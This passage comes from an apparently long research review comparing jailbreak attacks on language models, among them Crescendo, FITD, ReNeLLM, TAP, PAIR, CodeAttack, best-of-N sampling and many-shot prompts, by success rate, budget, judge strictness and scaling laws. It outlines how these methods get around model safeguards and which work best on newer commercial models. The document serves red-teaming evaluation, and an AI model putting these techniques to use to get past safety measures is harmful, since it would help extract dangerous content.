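|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Writes each message after reading the last reply | Up to 10 retries of a refused message instead of 3 |
| XTeaming | Follows a prepared strategy but adapts each message | Ten strategies instead of one |
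| Chain of Attack (CoA) | Plans the messages in advance and checks whether replies move closer to the goal | Three candidate plans instead of one, and more room to retry and backtrack |
| ActorBreaker | Plans the conversation around an "actor" linked to the goal | Five actors instead of one |
| Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) | Plans a gradual path from a harmless request | Three draft paths, merged into one, and more tries at the opening |

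The next table shows the ASR on two of the four targets, as measured by each attack's own judge.

| Attack | GPT-5, abundant | GPT-5, limited | GPT-4o, abundant | GPT-4o, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 64.8% | 30.8% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 86.8% | 79.3% |

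ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on all four targets. When a conversation fails, ActorBreaker starts again with a different actor, and XTeaming starts again with a different strategy. CoA keeps retrying and backtracking until it succeeds or runs out of calls. All three rely on abandoning conversations that go badly, which they have little room to do within ten calls.

Crescendo and FITD changed much less. Crescendo did five points better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a test of 159 requests.

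Crescendo's stability depends partly on how the researchers defined its larger budget. They gave it more retries but no restarts, whereas its inventors ran the whole attack ten times on each task. The results suggest that a fourth or tenth attempt at rewording a refused message rarely helps. They don't measure the effect of restarting, but a later experiment in the same study suggests that restarting does help.

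### Extra calls bring diminishing returns

The abundant budget would pay for five limited runs of XTeaming. If each run broke 31.8% of the requests on GPT-5 and the runs were independent, five of them would break

$$1 - (1 - 0.318)^5 \approx 85\%$$

XTeaming actually reached 56.6%. This is probably because some requests are harder than others, so further runs soon succeed on the easy ones and then mostly fail on the rest.

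A larger search budget also raises the number of target calls per success. If XTeaming always used its full budget on GPT-5, it would make about 88 target calls per success in the abundant setting and 31 in the limited one. The true figures are lower because the attack stops when it succeeds.

The limit on interactions may not cover every call to the target. In a later experiment, the researchers removed a check from FITD because it called the target outside their framework. CoA also queries the target without the conversation history to measure the history's effect. A full count would include both kinds of call.

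### The judge can matter more than the budget

Zhang and colleagues next counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. Two of them, taken from CoA and FITD, give a yes-or-no verdict, and the third scores replies from 1 to 5. On GPT-4o with the abundant budget, FITD's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and CoA's from 92.5% to 49.1%. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

Every judge used GPT-4o, so the judges differed only in their written instructions. FITD's own judge and CoA's judge were about equally lenient on the other attacks, but CoA's judge accepted less than half as many of FITD's results. The researchers suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack may fit that attack too closely.

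The stricter test is also biased, against FITD. Crescendo and XTeaming used the five-point judge from the start, and it was generally the strictest of the three. FITD stopped as soon as its own lenient judge scored an answer as a success, even if another turn would have produced one that passed all three. Its 17.6% may therefore understate how well it would do with a better judge.

A lenient judge also makes a large budget look more useful than it is. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed replies, and the errors are independent. Over $K$ replies, the chance of at least one false success is

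$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

If a judge mislabeled 5% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 40% after 10 replies and 92% after 50. The attack would appear to improve with more replies even if the target never gave a harmful answer.

Real errors can be much larger than 5%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when the model Qwen3-30B judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one target model, the researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring model had picked as the best and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

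### The ranking with both controls

The next table gives the ASR in MT-JailBench with the limited budget and agreement among all three judges.

| Target | Crescendo | XTeaming | CoA | ActorBreaker | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |

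On GPT-5, Crescendo rises from last place under the original conditions to second, and CoA falls from 81.1% to 11.3%. Crescendo and XTeaming differ by only four to eight points, too little to establish which is better on any one target. Their lead over ActorBreaker and FITD is much clearer, except on GPT-5, where every rate is low.

A larger search budget still helps XTeaming and ActorBreaker under strict judging, so lenient judging doesn't fully explain its effect on them. When all three judges had to agree, moving from the abundant to the limited setting on GPT-5 cut XTeaming's success rate from 37.7% to 25.2% and ActorBreaker's from 25.8% to 10.7%. Crescendo's rate changed little, from 19.0% to 18.3%.

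### Which parts of an attack use the budget well?

MT-JailBench also lets researchers swap parts between attacks. Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced three parts in turn: how it writes messages, how it revises a failed message, and how it decides whether to continue or retry. They allowed 20 interactions and used GPT-4o as the target.

The method of writing messages mattered most, and replacing Crescendo's method with any of the others lowered the success rate substantially. The other two parts had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, write each message after seeing the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages beforehand, so reading the replies seems worth the additional attacker calls. But the researchers had to simplify some parts to make them interchangeable, so a part may have performed worse here than in its original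 attack.

An attack's design affects its success even when the limit on calls is the same. CrescendoX combines Crescendo's message writing with XTeaming's revision and control rules. With no restarts and at most 20 interactions, it beat both of them on 19 of 21 targets, judged on the five-point scale. On GPT-5 it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for XTeaming. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

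A separate experiment tested whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies. The researchers ran Crescendo's message writer up to 15 times on each request, relying on random variation in the attacker model's output. They compared it with XTeaming's writer, which used a new prepared strategy each time. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

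One reason may be that XTeaming's strategies differ less in practice than in their descriptions. Its opening messages varied slightly more between runs than Crescendo's, but over whole conversations the two were almost equally varied. An attacker could skip writing a list of strategies and rerun a good message writer instead. This variety is also the evidence that Crescendo benefits from restarts, which the budget comparison didn't allow.

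### What human testers achieved, and at what cost

Human attackers also search as they conduct a conversation, and this takes working time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. The red-teamers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of 240 HarmBench requests, depending on the defence. On the three defences that the researchers could also test with automated attacks, six of these attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the requests.

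Up to three testers could try each request, with at most 30 minutes per tester. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, excluding time spent on failures. If every failure used one full session, each success would have taken about 17 minutes of testing on the weakest defence and 42 minutes on the strongest. At a hypothetical wage of \$50 an hour, that testing would cost about \$14 and \$35, excluding pay for reviewing the results. The charges for using the target model in the worked example of a ten-turn conversation were less than two cents.

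Attacks on specialist subjects took far more time. The researchers tested a model trained to forget hazardous biology, using 43 questions. The testers, who had no technical background in biology, spent 240 hours on it and succeeded less often than on HarmBench. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, so even if the testers had succeeded on all 43 questions, those successes would account for only about 15 of the 240 hours.

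Li and colleagues caution against directly comparing their results with those of automated attacks, and describe human red-teaming as "orders of magnitude more costly". Their skilled testers had half an hour, but they could send any number of messages and vary the randomness of the target's replies. More than 90% of the testers' HarmBench successes took more than one turn, but no group was limited to a single message, so the results don't show how much of that success came from using multiple turns.

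### Do the turns help, or only the attempts?

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to get a harmful answer, so comparing it with a single-turn attempt is unfair. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success for attacks of five turns and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the gain to adapting over the conversation. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, so five separate prompts would probably succeed less often. Still, the two published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the gain came from the conversation.

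Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful response. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of their 50 harmful requests with no attack. With one response per request, their Qwen3 judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, though the researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A multi-turn attack that makes dozens of calls should have to beat a repeated-sampling baseline.

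Trained attackers also often succeed without much conversation. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacker model trained in persuasion succeeded on 67.2% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with its first message. The total rose to 78.3% after the second turn and 79.7% after the third. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained against an AI agent reached a peak success rate of 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one, although the single-turn version had a larger token budget. Both versions ended up using prompts of only about 70 tokens.

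### The same attack with and without turns

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which introduced M2S, provides a cleaner test by holding the content constant and changing only the format. It took the 537 successful conversations from the human testing project and merged the user's messages in each into a single prompt in three different ways, leaving out the target's replies. On GPT-4o, the single prompts succeeded 68.2% to 85.8% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the original conversations. On Llama 3 70B, they succeeded 59.2% to 63.1% of the time, compared with 67.0%.

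The paper's reported success rates, up to 95.9%, count the best of three single-turn versions of each conversation, which gives the single-turn attack three tries and the original conversation one. Even without this advantage, the results show that many successful conversations can be repeated as a single prompt. The merged prompt saves tokens on later use, but testers first had to find the attack by writing messages while reading the target's replies.

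*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison using disguised requests and hand-labelled results. Success averaged 21.0% in one message and 24.1% over several, but the difference varied widely between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one. Some of these differences between formats could be random, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but chance alone would not favour several turns so strongly on Claude 3 Opus and a single turn so strongly on GPT-3.5.

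### Evidence that the turns do help

Other experiments suggest that the order and content of the turns matter. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 multi-turn methods and reports controlled tests of some of them. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised a harmful goal across turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. If extra turns helped only by providing more attempts, their organisation shouldn't matter.

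*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations, kept the final message and had the target answer it again. The answer became safe in 47.1% of cases, so roughly half of the earlier exchanges seemed necessary. This is probably an overestimate, because the target might sometimes have answered safely on a second try even with the whole conversation.

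The same researchers' comparison of attacks suggests that how much multiple turns help depends on the target model. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, three single-turn methods each succeeded on fewer than 4% of HarmBench requests, while the multi-turn ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker) succeeded on 41%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-turn method succeeded on 71%, compared with 64% for Crescendo and 35% for ActorAttack, both multi-turn. The methods used different attacker models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of using multiple turns.

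*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the advantage of multi-turn prompts grows with the number of turns, even when each attack gets only one attempt, which rules out retries as the explanation. However, the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, and the single-turn prompts came from a different generator, so the choice of prompts could account for some of the gap.

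An overall increase can also come mostly from one kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorised payments. Across six kinds of attack, these payments rose from 10 in about 36,600 single-turn trials to 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn trials, nearly a fourteenfold increase in the rate. Attacks using forged receipts accounted for 112 of the 130. Without them, the rate only doubled, based on just 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn payments.

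MT-JailBench can't show how much of multi-turn success comes from a larger search budget, because all five of its attacks use conversations. A direct test would compare three ways to use the same number of target calls on each request: an attacker model holds a conversation, the same model writes fresh prompts using the same feedback, or the original request is resent unchanged. With the same judge throughout, the difference in success between the conversation and the fresh prompts would measure what the turns add, and the difference between the fresh prompts and the resent request would measure what the attacker model adds.

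## Do attacker models beat simpler methods on an equal budget?

Attacker models usually don't beat simpler methods on an equal budget, at least when the attacker model is small. He et al. limited each of 11 attacks to 100 target calls per request. Six of the seven that used an attacker model did worse on average than repeated sampling, which only makes random changes to the request's spelling. The seventh, ReNeLLM, beat every other method. These results change with the target, the budget and the attacker model. None of the 11 attacks was a many-shot or multi-turn jailbreak.

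### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

The main test used 200 HarmBench requests and five targets: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Attacks that needed an attacker model used Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, was the judge. Each attack stopped at its first success.

Three of the attacks disguise a request with fixed, hand-written templates. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, CipherChat encodes it, and DeepInception sets it inside layers of fiction. He et al. sent each template once, so these attacks ran out of prompts after five or eight calls.

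In repeated sampling, also called best-of-N, a simple program randomly alters the letters and capitalisation of a request and sends the variants until one gets an answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the method and reports that successful prompts often fail when resent. At a standard randomness setting, resending a successful text prompt worked 46% of the time on Claude Sonnet and 15% on Gemini Pro.

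| Attack | Attacker model | Average ASR, five targets | ASR on GPT-4o | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 98.7% | 98.5% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | No | 90.7% | 89.0% | 8 at most |
| CipherChat | No | 88.5% | 96.0% | 5 at most |
| Repeated sampling | No | 81.3% | 54.5% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Yes | 70.3% | 85.0% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Yes | 65.9% | 63.0% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes | 61.7% | 72.5% | 51.2 |
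| PAIR | Yes | 60.8% | 78.5% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 43.7% | 15.0% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 27.7% | 29.5% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | No | 24.1% | 34.0% | 8 at most |

TAP and repeated sampling made almost the same number of target calls on average, but TAP also had to run an attacker model and succeeded on fewer requests. The ranking below ReNeLLM held up reasonably well when the researchers switched to another 7B attacker model, a second set of requests, or both. In each case, repeated sampling still had a higher average than the other six attacks that use attacker models.

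The results behind these averages differ widely between targets. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model of the five, five of the seven attacks with attacker models beat repeated sampling. Dividing average target calls by the ASR gives about 118 calls per success for repeated sampling on GPT-4o, 37 for PAIR and 32 for TAP. On gpt-oss-120b, repeated sampling did better, with an ASR of 71.0% compared with 22.5% for TAP. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that an attack like AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy from the target's replies, gets little information from them. The same could be true of TAP and PAIR, whereas the random changes in repeated sampling don't depend on feedback.

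A 7B attacker model is also weak. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed far less often when the target is more capable than the attacker, as several of these targets are. The test shows that a small, general-purpose attacker model often adds less than random noise does, but not how a leading model would have done in the same role.

### The ranking changes with the budget

With a limit of 5 target calls on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses an attacker model, broke 60.5% of the requests, and repeated sampling with random changes broke 43.5%. With 100 calls, repeated sampling broke 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The choice of call limit would therefore have changed which method researchers recommended.

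The next table shows the same pattern on JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five targets.

| Target-call limit | ReNeLLM | TAP | Repeated sampling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
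| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

An attacker model is most useful here when target calls are limited, for example because the provider closes suspicious accounts quickly. But fixed templates also work well on a small budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests with one call per request, and neither PAIR nor repeated sampling exceeded that rate within ten calls.

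Some of the smaller gaps could be chance. The lead of 96.0% over 91.5% is nine requests out of 200. When He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times, the general shape of the curves was stable, though the margins of error overlapped for some attacks. Resampling doesn't measure how much results vary when an attack is run again. Their tables give a hint of the size of that variation. Repeated sampling uses no attacker model, yet it averages 81.3% in one set of HarmBench results and 78.4% in the other. The paper describes such results as unchanged between the two sets, so the difference may also be a reporting error.

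### A trained attacker can win

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two existing attacker models trained specifically for jailbreaking. They sampled prompts repeatedly from each model, as they did with random spelling changes, so all three methods can be compared at an equal number of calls to the target model.

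Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker model beat random changes over 200 attempts and another did worse. ADV-LLM, which learned to write adversarial endings for prompts by attacking Llama 3 8B, did better than random changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. By the end, it had succeeded on 66.9% of 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 83.3% for random changes and 98.8% for Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model whose training rewarded varied attacks.

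ADV-LLM broke every request on Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to the model family it trained against, within 1,000 attempts, but only 75.2% on GPT-4.1-mini. One likely reason is that its prompts suit that family, so many attempts on another model repeat the same failure. An attacker with a large budget needs prompts that fail for different reasons, and random changes add some of that variety at no extra cost.

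These figures count only target calls. Jailbreak-R1 also has to generate each prompt, and someone had to train it first.

### Trading target calls for attacker calls

ReNeLLM's attacker model rewrites the request, and the attack then places it in a ready-made scenario, such as code to complete. A filter checks that the rewritten request is still harmful before the attack contacts the target. If it isn't, the attacker model tries again, so ReNeLLM uses few target calls but many attacker calls.

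He and colleagues use a Pareto frontier to compare attacks by the number of target calls and attacker calls they use. An attack is on the frontier if no other attack does at least as well on both counts and better on one. Choosing among these attacks means deciding which kind of call matters more. An attack off the frontier is a poor choice regardless of that decision. The table shows the limit on target calls at which each attack reached a given success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, and the average number of attacker calls it had used by then.

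| Attack | Target-call limit for 60% | Attacker calls | Target-call limit for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

All four attacks are on the frontier at 60%. At 90%, TAP is not, because ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming both need fewer calls of each kind.

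Whether ReNeLLM or PAIR is cheaper at 60% depends on the relative price of target and attacker calls. PAIR makes about one attacker call for each target call, so it averaged roughly seven of each. ReNeLLM made one target call and 17.5 attacker calls, not counting its filter. If the filter is ignored, ReNeLLM is cheaper when a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. That is likely when the target is a large commercial model and the attacker model runs on a home computer.

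The researchers included only attacks that use attacker models in this frontier. CodeAttack succeeded on 95% of the same requests with at most eight calls to the target model and none to an attacker model. Adding it would remove TAP, Rainbow Teaming and PAIR from the frontier at both success rates, and only ReNeLLM could remain.

ReNeLLM relies on hand-written scenarios, so its success isn't due to the attacker model alone. He and colleagues tested the effects of rewriting and templates separately with ReCode, an attack that rewrites the request once, adds random spelling changes and wraps the result in a code template. Within 20 target calls, and with GPT-4o as the judge, ReCode succeeded on 98% of the JailbreakBench requests against gpt-oss-120b. It succeeded on 66% without the template and 43% without the rewriting, although the version without rewriting had only five prompts to try. Both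 the rewriting and the template seem to matter on this target. Restoring ReNeLLM's filter raised the attacker calls from 3.0 to 9.2 per request, and the success rate was 95%, so most of ReNeLLM's rewriting may be unnecessary. The simple methods did much worse on newer commercial models than on these open ones.

### The same question in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared fixed templates with PAIR by the computation each needed to succeed on half the requests, measured in TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations). For each attempt, the template attack disguises the request with one of eight known templates, picked at random. Both attacks could call the target up to ten times per HarmBench request, and PAIR again used Qwen2.5-7B as its attacker.

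| Target | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: ASR at 10 calls | PAIR: ASR at 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 SFT | 52.4 | Not reached | 50% | 42% |
| Tulu3 DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 67% | 75% |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 83% | 75% |

Tulu3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the three versions come from successive stages of its training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

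Templates reached 50% with less computation than PAIR on all nine models tested with both attacks, including three not shown, but PAIR sometimes finished ahead. On Qwen3-4B, templates reached 50% with about a third less computation but stalled at 86%, while PAIR reached 98%. An attacker who wants any harmful answer would start with templates, but might have to move on to PAIR to get a particular answer.

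This is the opposite of the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, where the attacker model led early and the simple method caught up. The simple methods probably account for the difference, since eight templates soon run out while random changes can produce new variants indefinitely.

The compute totals may be unreliable. By the paper's formula and stated text lengths, a single attempt on an 8B target, scored by the 8B judge, should take about 36 TFLOPs, which is more than the 25.7 reported for breaking half the requests on Tulu3 RLVR. Both attacks run the judge at every attempt, so if the totals understate the judge's compute, the true ratio between the two attacks could be smaller than the table implies. The success rates at ten calls don't depend on this calculation.

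*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compared four kinds of attack by the computation they used, and found that prompting methods tended to be more efficient than methods that optimise a prompt mathematically. In the Tulu3 RLVR test, a white-box optimisation attack needed 504 TFLOPs to reach 50%, seven times as much as PAIR.

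### How success grows with more attempts

Suppose each attempt on one request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

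A test set contains both easy and hard requests, so its average behaves differently. In the invented example below, half the requests have a $p$ of 20% and the other half have a $p$ of 0.2%. The last column shows a test set with the same average, but where every request has a $p$ of 10.1%.

| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | Average ASR | If all requests were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |
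| 10 | 89% | 2% | 46% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 59% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The attack quickly succeeds on the easy requests, and after that almost all the attempts go to the hard ones. The slowdown between 10 and 100 attempts doesn't mean the attack has reached its limit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this averaging produces a power law. Let $f(p)$ describe how common requests of each difficulty are, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$, so for large $N$ the share of requests still unbroken is

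$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp\;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given $b$. Roughly speaking, $N$ attempts break the requests whose $p$ is well above $1/N$, and the curve depends on how many lie below that. With $b = 0.5$, halving the share of unbroken requests takes four times as many attempts.

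They checked this against data from the original repeated-sampling experiments on 159 HarmBench requests. Failure fell exponentially on each request, while the average followed a power law on most models. On Llama 3 8B, however, average success rose faster than a power law. The attack had succeeded on every request to that model within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the increase.

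### Forecasting a large attack from a small one

A developer can use such a curve to estimate what thousands of attempts would achieve without making them. Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $n$ is the number of attempts already made on each request, their preferred forecast is

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

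The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the pattern of successes across requests. If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

With 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It goes wrong on requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because it predicts that later attempts will never succeed either.

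Researchers disagree about the curve at larger budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when they sampled replies to plain harmful requests. When they added adversarial text to the prompt, failures on weaker models fell faster, in line with

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Here $\nu$ is the power-law exponent and $\mu$ sets the rate of the additional exponential decline. In their explanation, a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success on every attempt, and this minimum determines the curve when $N$ is large.

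Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential part of the curve can come from having a limited number of test requests. Once all but the hardest request have broken, the curve follows that one request, and failure on a single request always falls exponentially. When Biroli used more requests, the curve became exponential later, which fits this explanation. The same shape could therefore come from a strong attack or a small test set, and researchers need large test sets to tell which.

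Biroli also disputes the power law. In experiments on Qwen models with up to 10,000 attempts per request, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts. A five-number model fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. If the exponent rises, a fixed power law fitted to a small test will underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

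Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do. However, a check with spelling changes showed a similar structure. The judge was also unreliable. People who reviewed a sample of one model's replies found only 14% of the supposed jailbreaks harmful. The forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge, and people agreed with 79% of that judge's verdicts.

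Wang and colleagues fitted another curve, a saturating exponential, which climbs quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. A ceiling makes sense for an attack with a fixed stock of prompts, such as eight templates. Assuming one is riskier for repeated sampling, where the success rate may level off only temporarily, after the easy requests have succeeded and before the hard ones do.

### No direct test of many-shot against multi-turn

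None of these studies compares many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks on an equal budget. Neither He and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues tested either kind.

Both studies also leave out the work of inventing and testing templates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as needing no computation. This omission makes little difference for an attacker who copies published templates, but it could leave out most of the work for someone who has to write new ones after a developer blocks the old ones.

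The closest comparison is in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, which reports results for many-shot prompts and PAIR on 80 HarmBench requests.

| Target | Many-shot | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 15.3% |

Each attack won on two targets. The researchers didn't equalise the budgets, and they used each target as its own attacker model, so PAIR's strength varied between targets. PAIR also sends single prompts, so even a fair version of this test wouldn't show how demonstrations compare with an attacker model that holds a conversation.

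The published scaling laws don't allow an equal-budget comparison, because they don't give success per token or per dollar. A reader of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, asked how its power-law exponent compares with the many-shot one. Its exponent describes how the share of harmful requests that succeed changes as the attacker makes more calls to the model, while the many-shot exponent describes how the probability of a particular harmful response changes as one prompt gets longer.

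Researchers running a direct test would also have to choose whether to hold calls or tokens equal. Ten target calls allow ten 256-shot prompts or one ten-turn conversation. The ten prompts contain about 700,000 input tokens, enough for 30 such conversations. Equal calls would therefore favour the many-shot attack and equal tokens would favour the conversation, so the researchers would need to run the test both ways.

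## What does a cheaper attack give up?

The main drawback of cheaper attacks is that they succeed less often against newer commercial models. A fixed prompt also doesn't change in response to a refusal, and it may stop working once a developer trains the target to resist it. But cheaper attacks don't necessarily produce worse answers. In the most direct test of accuracy, many-shot prompts reduced the accuracy of the target's answers only a little, while attacks that used an attacker model reduced it the most. There is less evidence on how easily a provider can detect each kind of attack.

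### Success against newer commercial models

After their 100-call comparison, He et al. ran a test that was limited to 20 calls to the target model and included three newer commercial models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | Two gpt-oss models (average) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three commercial models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 34.5% | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |
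| Fixed templates (CodeAttack) | 81.0% | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% |
| TAP | 45.5% | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 89.5% | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 100-call results because the second test used JailbreakBench throughout, a smaller budget and a different judge. That judge, GPT-4o, counted only the highest score on a five-point scale as a success. The open gpt-oss models were tested the same way, so comparing the commercial models with them is fairer. From the open to the commercial models, the success rate fell from 81% to 18% for the templates and from 35% to 7% for repeated sampling, but only from 46% to 35% for TAP.

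The pattern doesn't hold for every model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, TAP did no better than the templates, and ReNeLLM beat both by more than 40 points. Twenty calls may also be too few to judge repeated sampling, because its average success on the commercial models was still rising, from 1.7% after 5 calls to 7.0% after 20. But TAP gained more over the same range, from 12.7% to 35.0%.

Repeated sampling needs no attacker model, but its low success rate makes it expensive on these targets. At 20 target calls per request, it would use about 286 target calls per success. TAP would use at most 57, plus about 134 attacker calls. Repeated sampling would be cheaper only if a target call cost less than about 60% as much as an attacker call. That is unlikely when the target is a leading commercial model and the attacker model has 7 billion parameters.

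An attack that needs few resources can still be strong. ReCode, for example, averaged 70.3% on the three commercial models, well above all four attacks in the table.

Reducing an attack's search can matter as much as switching to another method. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed fictional template with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses and the template could use one. When each could use five responses, the template led by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

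None of these tests included many-shot jailbreaking, but its low success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that it has the same weakness.

### Scoring the quality of an answer

A target can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a score that takes this into account:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

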